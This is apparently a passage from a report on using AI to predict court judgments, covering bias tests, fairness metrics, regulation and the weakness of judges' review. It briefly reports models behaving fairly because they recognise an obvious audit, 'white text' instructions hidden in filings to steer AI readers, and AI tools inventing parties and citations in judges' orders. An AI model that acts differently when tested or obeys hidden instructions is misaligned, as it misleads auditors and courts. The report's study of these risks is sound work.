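Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested personal attributes directly in *LLMs on Trial*. They altered one detail at a time in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, which gave 177,100 versions. The 65 kinds of detail included the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial. They left out cases in which a detail was legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case, and had 16 language models decide the sentences.

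Changing an irrelevant detail changed the predicted sentence in more than 15% of cases on average. Some of these changes may again be random, so Hu and colleagues also tested for bias, where a detail shifts sentences consistently in one direction. They tested 96 alternatives at the 10% significance level, so about ten should look significant by chance even for an unbiased model. At temperature zero, 14 of 15 models had more significant results than chance would explain.

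The models generally predicted shorter sentences for women when sex made a difference, and tended to predict longer ones for defendants registered in rural areas when household registration did. Earlier research found both patterns in human courts. But the models were poor at predicting sentences in general, with an average error of 65 months, and most were small models that do not reason at length before answering.

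Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, tested a Czech divorce. They described a couple with children and added one of nine faults to either parent, such as heavy drinking, violence towards the other parent or moving the children to Prague without consent. Four models then proposed how to divide the children's time, 20 times for each combination. In one version the parents were Adam and Eve, and in the other they were Parent1 and Parent2. The table shows the average percentage of time that went to the parent with the fault:

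| Model | Adam | Parent1 | Eve | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4 | 32.8 | 35.4 | 31.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5 | 27.3 | 33.0 | 30.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7 | 38.5 | 40.7 | 41.6 |

Comparing Adam with Eve is unfair because Eve took parental leave and earns less. The same is true of Parent2, so the effect of the name is the difference between Eve and Parent2, or between Adam and Parent1. The name "Adam" lowered the father's result by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The name "Eve" raised the mother's by about three points with two of the models and by 14 with Claude, but lowered it by one with Llama.

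Claude's large gap may be partly a recording error. When Adam was violent towards Eve, he received 27% of the parenting time, which left her 73%. When Eve was violent towards Adam, her recorded share was 68%, although Parent2 received only 30% for the same conduct. The program would produce a similar result if it sometimes recorded the innocent parent's share by mistake. This explanation is hard to check because the researchers did not keep most of the original answers. They describe their results as preliminary and did not test for statistical significance.

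Several other tests found little effect. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested 11 models across 30 fields and found that changing a person's demographic details reversed 2.2% of decisions, and almost none in criminal justice. Changing how a question was framed reversed 5.0%. Sympathy for a party can also affect decisions, though whether it should is disputed. Posner and Saran found that the defendant's attitude influenced half of the newer models that could read the complete war crimes file.

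A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, varying only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons found a significant difference. But the models nearly always recognised an obvious test, and being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect did. The study did not include court cases.

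Whether a model treats like cases alike can also depend on how the question is worded. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) tested models on pairs of people in criminal justice scenarios, asking either what should happen or what does happen. Where the two people differed only in race, Claude Opus 4.6 never treated them differently when asked what should happen, but did so in 93% of scenarios when asked what does happen. GPT-5.5 treated them alike under both wordings. A request to forecast a court's decision resembles the question about what does happen. If courts treat two groups differently, an accurate forecast will differ as well, so a model that treats people alike when asked what should happen can still predict unequal outcomes.

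### Error rates that differ between groups

A system may ignore everyone's gender and still work worse for women, for example because their cases are rarer in the training data. *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) compared the performance of small transformers across groups in several courts. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, macro-F1 was 70.2 for cases against central or eastern European states and 48.7 for those against other states. The first group made up 80% of the training cases.

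The amount of training data did not fully explain the differences in scores. In the Swiss appeals, public law had the most training cases of any area but the lowest score, 56.9, while criminal law scored 83.4. The researchers tried four training methods designed to reduce such gaps, and none worked reliably.

More recent work on the European cases has not solved the problem. *HALF* (2025) adapts the task for language models, but many of the cases did not record the applicant's gender, so it used o4-mini to infer gender from the judgment. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tried to remove stereotypes from a version of BERT trained on legal text by changing how the model represents words for warmth and competence, two qualities on which people often stereotype groups. The gaps between groups barely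 changed, while the model's explanations became less faithful, so a change in a model's explanations is not evidence that it has become fairer.

El Kacemi and colleagues assigned cases to groups by searching for keywords. For gender, 931 of the 1,000 test cases contained a keyword. The resulting "gender gap" therefore compares cases that mention gender with the 69 that do not, and shows little about men and women.

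### When fairness measures conflict

Better data would not settle which gap matters. Suppose two groups each bring 100 claims, and the court grants 50 of the first group's and 20 of the second's. In both groups, a system correctly predicts 80% of the wins and wrongly predicts a win in 20% of the losses.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the court granted | 50 | 20 |
| Wins correctly predicted | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
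| Losses wrongly predicted as wins | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All predicted wins | 50 | 32 |
| Predicted wins that were right | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The system satisfies equalised odds, which requires both groups to have the same error rate for real wins and the same error rate for real losses. It fails demographic parity, which requires both groups to have the same share of predicted wins, because the shares are 50% and 32%. The ratio of those shares, called disparate impact, is 0.64, below the common warning threshold of 0.8. The system also fails predictive parity, which requires a predicted win to be equally likely to be correct for both groups.

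The conflict follows from the arithmetic. If w is the share of claims that succeed, the reliability of a predicted win is

0.8w / [0.8w + 0.2(1 − w)]

which falls as w falls. A designer could make predicted wins 80% reliable in the second group by cutting the wrong ones from 16 to 4. But then the system would wrongly predict a win in 5% of that group's losses, against 20% in the first group. Both measures can be equal only if the groups succeed equally often or the system never wrongly predicts a win.

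Whether like cases get like predictions was the central question in a dispute about COMPAS, a US program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists reported that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company behind it replied that a given score was equally reliable for both groups.

The right measure depends on what people do with the prediction. A tenant in the second group who rejects a settlement because the system predicts a win has only an even chance of winning. A legal aid office that accepts only predicted wins would help 80% of the eventual winners in each group, so it might prefer equalised odds.

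### How bias enters the labels

All of these measures except demographic parity and disparate impact treat the court's decision as the correct answer. Suppose each group had 50 legally valid claims, but the court wrongly rejected 30 from the second group. The training data record those 30 as losses. If the system's mistakes are spread evenly, it will predict a loss for 24 of them, and the test will count all 24 as correct. The system will still satisfy equalised odds. A system that recognised all 30 claims as valid would score worse on accuracy and would appear to favour the second group.

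Something similar may have happened in *The Judge Variable*, a study of asylum decisions. The researchers selected three judges who often granted asylum and three who rarely or never did. Members of vulnerable groups had disproportionately come before the judges who rarely or never did. The model's F1 rose from 89.8 to 93.8 on these six judges' decisions, and the paper attributes the high score to the model's ability to reproduce institutional patterns. Legal reasons, such as whether the judge found an applicant credible, helped the model less than administrative information about the case.

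The results of Hu and colleagues also suggest that models learn bias from the labels, because the models whose predicted sentences were closest to the real ones showed more bias. But some models also reacted to a defendant's sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments rarely mention, so they must have learned that association elsewhere.

Unequal outcomes do not prove that the labels are unfair. Czech law on the care of children after divorce is gender-neutral, yet Harašta and colleagues cite official statistics showing that mothers received sole custody in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024. The earlier figure may reflect judges' assumptions about mothers, but it may also reflect what parents asked for and who had been looking after the children. Outcomes alone are not enough to tell these causes apart. Either way, a model trained on the 2012 decisions would predict sole custody for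 the mother too often today.

### Do explicit rules make prediction fairer?

Explicit rules can guarantee one kind of equal treatment. LexGuard's formulas contain no variable for gender, ethnicity or wealth, so if two defendants differ only in those attributes and the system extracts the same facts about them, the solver must find the same articles and the same sentencing range. Ordinary training cannot give a neural network this guarantee.

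*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether debt collectors have met the legal requirements for winning a case by default, usually because the defendant never responded. The researchers changed the defendants' names in 155 cases to suggest different races and genders, and accuracy differed by at most 0.0076 between groups. They think there was probably less room for bias than with an open question because the requirements are factual. But they did not compare the tool with one that lacked explicit requirements, and other tests without such requirements found similarly small effects. They also changed only names, although an address or a list of purchases can reveal a person's background too.

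The guarantee also depends on the facts, which a language model extracts after reading the whole case, including the irrelevant parts. In one of LexGuard's published examples, a man who sold two grams of methamphetamine had earlier been in administrative detention and compulsory drug treatment, but the case text mentions no earlier conviction. Both the prosecution model and the defence model nevertheless recorded earlier convictions, and the solver accepted the article on repeat offenders. If police detain members of one group more often, mistakes like this will affect that group more often, even though the group does not appear in the formulas.

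Someone also has to decide which facts are irrelevant. A programmer who removes gender from the Czech custody case still has to decide whether to keep parental leave, which mothers take more often than fathers. Parental leave is evidence of who has cared for the children, so removing it could be unfair to the parent who did.

A neutrally worded statute can still favour one group. In the Hunan fraud case, Deng received the minimum sentence partly because he had repaid the victim. A solver that applied the same rules to every defendant would not use wealth as an input, but a defendant too poor to repay the victim would get no credit for repayment.

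## What should a court require before it relies on such a tool?

A court should require more evidence that a tool is reliable when an error would do more harm or is less likely to be corrected. A tool that decides cases automatically therefore needs far more testing than one that gives a lawyer an estimate. Current rules in Europe, China, Britain and the United States mostly leave the decision to a human judge, but they set no minimum accuracy for the tools. Recent failures and experiments suggest that a judge's review is a weak safeguard by itself.

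### What an error costs

Suppose a tool reads the file in the deposit case and wrongly concludes that the landlord sent his list on time. The tenant is entitled to 2,000, and the harm from the error depends on who uses the tool.

| Use | What goes wrong | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's estimate | The tenant drops a good claim or settles for too little | Her lawyer, until she settles |
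| Sorting of filings | Her claim joins the wrong queue and waits for months | A clerk, if anyone notices |
| Draft for a judge | The draft gives the date as day 28, and the judgment repeats it | The judge, then an appeal court |
| Recommendation to a judge | The judge reads "landlord wins" before she opens the file | The judge, or the tenant if she learns of it |
| Decision | The tenant loses 2,000 | Only an appeal court, and an appeal may cost more than 2,000 |

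Sorting can be more dangerous than its place in the table suggests. If a program wrongly rejects a claim as inadmissible, no judge sees the claim or can notice the mistake.

The uses where errors do the most harm are also the hardest to test. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, point out that sorting requests by area of law is easy to check, because lawyers mostly agree on the right answer and the program has all the information it needs. Drafting is harder to check because competent lawyers disagree about how to write a legal document, and forecasting is harder because the outcome may depend on events that have not happened yet.

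### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if a court will use it to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers and users must meet requirements that include record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The recital exempts purely ancillary administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, from the high-risk category.

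The requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court that installs a drafting tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years before the requirements apply.

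The European Commission's published examples of high-risk systems include those that draft judgments and those that read the facts of a case and suggest how precedents apply to them. Keyword search, transcription of hearings and the assignment of cases by judges' workload are not high-risk. A program that sorts new claims by type is exempt, but it loses the exemption if it also recommends whether a claim is admissible, even if court staff review the recommendation. In May 2026 the Commission's full guidance on the classification was still a draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026).

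A judgment predictor would thus fall in the high-risk category when a judge uses it, but not when a tenant's lawyer or a litigation funder does.

Article 33 of a French law of 23 March 2019 forbids reusing the identity of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Predicting outcomes without regard to the judge's identity remains legal, but the ban also stops researchers from publishing how much named judges differ, which a litigant might want to know.

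In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI in the courts. It bars AI from deciding cases in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes. AI output can serve only as a reference, responsibility stays with the judge, and users may decline AI help at any time. The opinion also encourages courts to use AI to warn of judgments that deviate from the usual result. This can conflict with leaving decisions to judges, since a judge who expects to have to explain such a warning may find it easier to follow the usual result.

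For England and Wales, the current guidance is the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (8 October 2025). Judges are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name and must always read the underlying documents. The guidance lists summarising long texts as potentially useful but recommends against using AI for legal research and legal analysis. It also warns of "white text", instructions that a party hides in a document by printing them in white so that only a computer reads them. A predictor that reads filings is exposed to this trick, as the test of LexGuard with misleading text suggested.

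US federal courts have only interim guidance, which the judiciary circulated internally on 31 July 2025. According to a letter to the Senate from the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025), it cautions judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases and recommends that they verify all AI output independently. More guidance may follow within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report from September. State courts make their own rules. New York's rules limit staff to approved products, require training, and warn that an approved product may still be unsuitable for a particular task, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff*.

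*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges by email, and 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool for court work at least once, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily, according to Bloomberg Law's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). The most common use was legal research, one of the two tasks that the English guidance recommends against. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the true shares could be lower.

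### Orders that judges had to withdraw

In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew or replaced orders that contained errors from AI tools. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew a decision in a securities lawsuit after an intern used ChatGPT for research without permission. He called the release of the draft a human error, according to *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors in US* (2025), a Reuters story in The Star.

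In the other case, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in schools and colleges on 20 July 2025. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the appeal court found the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, attributed to the law four phrases that do not appear in it, and cited declarations from four people who are not in the record. The state's lawyers reported errors two days later. The judge replaced the order with a corrected version that bore the original date, but this version still cited a case that does not exist.

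On 22 October 2026 the appeal court cancelled a later injunction in the case and transferred the case to another judge. It did not rule on whether the Mississippi law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction. Lawyers can fare worse, as when a federal judge in New York ordered an attorney to pay nearly $39,000 over false AI citations (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

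In his letter explaining the order, Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but this one was docketed without that review. The skipped review does not explain the corrected version, which the court issued after the other side had pointed out errors.

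In both cases, the judge's staff had used general tools to research or draft, not a judgment predictor. Errors in a predictor would be harder to find, because a reader can look up a citation to see whether the case exists but has no similar way to check whether a 70% chance of losing should have been 40%.

### Why a judge's review can fail

A simple calculation shows what a human check has to achieve. Let e be the share of the tool's answers that are wrong, c the share of those that the judge corrects, and h the share of right answers that she changes by mistake. The share of wrong results after her review is

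e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × h

Suppose the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, and the judge corrects 60% of its errors but changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones. The court then gets 5.8% of cases wrong, 4% because she missed the tool's error and 1.8% because she changed a right answer. If she would have been wrong in only 5% of cases working alone, the tool has made the court less accurate, even though she reviewed every case.

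Judges may correct too little because a number they have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested it on German legal professionals, most of them junior, in *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006). The participants read about a shoplifter and then rolled dice, loaded to give 3 or 9, to set the prosecutor's demand in months. Those who rolled 3 gave sentences of about five months on average, and those who rolled 9 gave about eight, although they had produced the number themselves. A predicted sentence looks more authoritative than a dice roll, so it may influence judges more.

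Results from real risk scores are more mixed. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia's use of scores in felony sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also continued to be lenient to young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk, and seemed to use the scores less over time. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai, Greiner and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which a judge saw a risk score for only some of the people arrested. The recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's cash bail decisions, and replacing the judge with the score would have made those decisions worse.

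Judges do not follow risk scores blindly, but they do not reliably correct them either. Leniency towards the young may be a sound legal choice that the score leaves out, so disagreement with a tool is not always an error. A fluent draft with reasons could be more persuasive than a numerical score. When Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's models gave opposite answers to the same question, their legal expert found no unsound analysis in either. A judge who reviews only the reasoning in a draft might therefore approve whichever answer the tool happened to produce.

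The judge could protect herself by reading the file first, but then the tool saves her much less time. A program used after she has drafted her decision cannot anchor her view, because she has already reached it. One of the Commission's examples is a program that compares the finished draft with the file and lists factual questions she has not addressed. It is exempt from the high-risk requirements as long as it does not suggest the answers.

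### Reasons that a party can contest

Linna and Linna (2025), in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, argue that every step of a judicial decision must be open to scrutiny by the parties, appeal courts and the public. To contest a result, a tenant needs to know the facts the tool used, the rule it applied and how it got from them to the answer. An output of "landlord wins, 80%" gives her none of these. If the tool instead reports that the landlord sent the list on day 28, she can produce the envelope with its postmark. If it reports that 35 days is close enough to 30, she can point to the statute.

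The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a weaker form of disclosure in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS score because the company that made the program kept its method secret. The court allowed the score, partly because he could check the answers and public records behind it, and partly because the judge had other grounds for the sentence, but it required written warnings about the score's limits. This let Loomis correct errors in the inputs but not in the weights the program gave them.

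The war crimes experiment suggested that judges, too, leave out their real reasons. Their written reasons are still useful, even when they did not cause the decision, because an appeal court can check whether they justify it. Similarly, the stated reasons of a tool whose reasoning is partly hidden can show that a result is legally defensible, but they cannot show that the tool ignored the tenant's name.

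A party also has to know that the court used a tool. The English guidance does not generally oblige judges to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, and under the US guidance, users need only consider whether to disclose. That may be reasonable for a spelling check, but if a tool recommends an outcome and the court doesn't disclose it, the party with the strongest motive to find an error won't know to look for one. In Mississippi, the state's lawyers could find the errors because they had the order and could compare it with the record.

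### What courts could gain

Delay in the present system harms litigants. Nair and Anish report 6.25 million cases pending in India's High Courts alone. A tenant who waits five years for 2,000 may settle for much less, so a tool that shortened the wait could help her even if it made occasional mistakes.

The least controversial gains come from work that involves no prediction. Three US appeal courts use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against local procedural rules. InternetUA reports that people without lawyers filed 49% of appeals in the Ninth Circuit last year, often in handwriting, and that the court uses AI to turn their papers into readable text. Anyone can find errors by comparing the two versions. In *Judges On AI* (Albright), a Texas federal judge argues that help with administration and organising documents would give judges more time for contested issues.

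Linna and Linna suggest that AI could serve as an assistant in large numbers of simple, repetitive cases and as a sparring partner for judges in complex ones. They cite a system for answering complaints in large-scale litigation that cut a lawyer's work from 16 hours to a few minutes. That figure comes from legal practice, and a court would save less time because the guidance requires it to read the file. The tool that checks default judgments may be a better model for courts, because in those cases the judge may be the only person who looks for mistakes.

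The strongest argument for prediction is that judges are inconsistent. In the car accident case, the federal judges disagreed, while GPT-5 never varied. A party's result should not depend on which judge hears her case. However, a shared tool repeats its errors. A judge who misreads the deadline harms the tenants in her court, but a tool with `Day < 30` in its code would misjudge every list sent on day 30 nationwide. Such an error is easier to fix once somebody finds it, but an appeal normally corrects only one case.

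### Seven tests

A court can turn these concerns into tests that a supplier must pass before anyone uses the tool on real cases. The table gives the closest published result for each test.

| Test | What the court should require | Has anyone met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Later cases | The test cases are newer than all the training data | Yes, for example Stiglitz on the US Supreme Court |
| Available input | The tool reads only documents that existed at the time of the forecast | Yes, Lera and colleagues, but few others |
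| Errors by outcome and group | Separate error rates for wins, losses and each group of parties | In part: researchers have measured gaps but not reliably closed them |
| Repeat runs | The same file gives the same answer, for example 20 times | GPT-5 on the car accident case; older models failed on harder questions |
| Abstention | The tool passes uncertain cases to a person | In part: Lera and colleagues' confident forecasts were reliable but rare |
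| Logs | A record of the facts, rules and software version behind each answer | In part: solver-based systems record facts and rules |
| Judges with the tool | Judges do better with it than without it | Not in the Dane County trial of risk scores |

No published system appears to have passed all seven. Lera and colleagues' system comes closest on the first two, but it makes forecasts for litigants and gives no legal reasons.

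The number of test cases matters as much as the score. If a tool's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets n cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives approximately

p = 3 / n

300 correct answers in a row support the claim that the tool errs in fewer than 1% of cases. Ten correct answers, the size of the Dutch bankruptcy test, are compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%. To support the 1% claim, the court needs 300 cases for each group and each outcome it cares about. A test with 1,000 convictions and two acquittals provides almost no information about innocent defendants.

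The court should run the tool repeatedly on the same appeals and count those for which any prediction differed. Nair and Anish ran each experiment five times and reported the average score and its spread, which is better practice than most, but an average does not show which appeals received different predictions.

Letting a tool abstain when it is unsure limits the damage from its errors, but also how much work it saves. If a court accepted only the most confident forecasts from Lera and colleagues' system, the system would settle about 50 of every 1,000 documents, with roughly two errors, and leave the rest to people. Judges have a duty to decide every case that reaches them, so the court would still need enough judges for the cases the tool leaves undecided.

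For the deposit case, a useful log would record "list sent on day 35, source: postmark", the text of the deadline in force on that date, the software version and the result, so that the tenant could check each entry. The AI Act as adopted requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but a log showing only when the program ran would not help her.

Researchers have neglected the seventh test most. A court could give judges files in which the draft contains a planted error, such as day 28 instead of day 35, and count how often they catch it. A second group of judges would decide the same files without a draft. The results would supply c and h in the calculation above, which nobody can estimate from the tool's accuracy alone.

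Few courts are ready to run these tests. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* quotes Judge Xavier Rodriguez, a co-author of the survey of federal judges, calling courts "woefully deficient" at vetting AI platforms. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) proposes a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could try out the newest models. A court could also run the tests there on closed files, without sending the files to a company.

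A pass is valid only for the version the court tested and the law at the time. Suppliers update their models often, and scores can fall when the law or the cases change, as happened in Ukraine. The court should therefore repeat the tests after every change to the model or the statute, and suspend the tool until it has the results.
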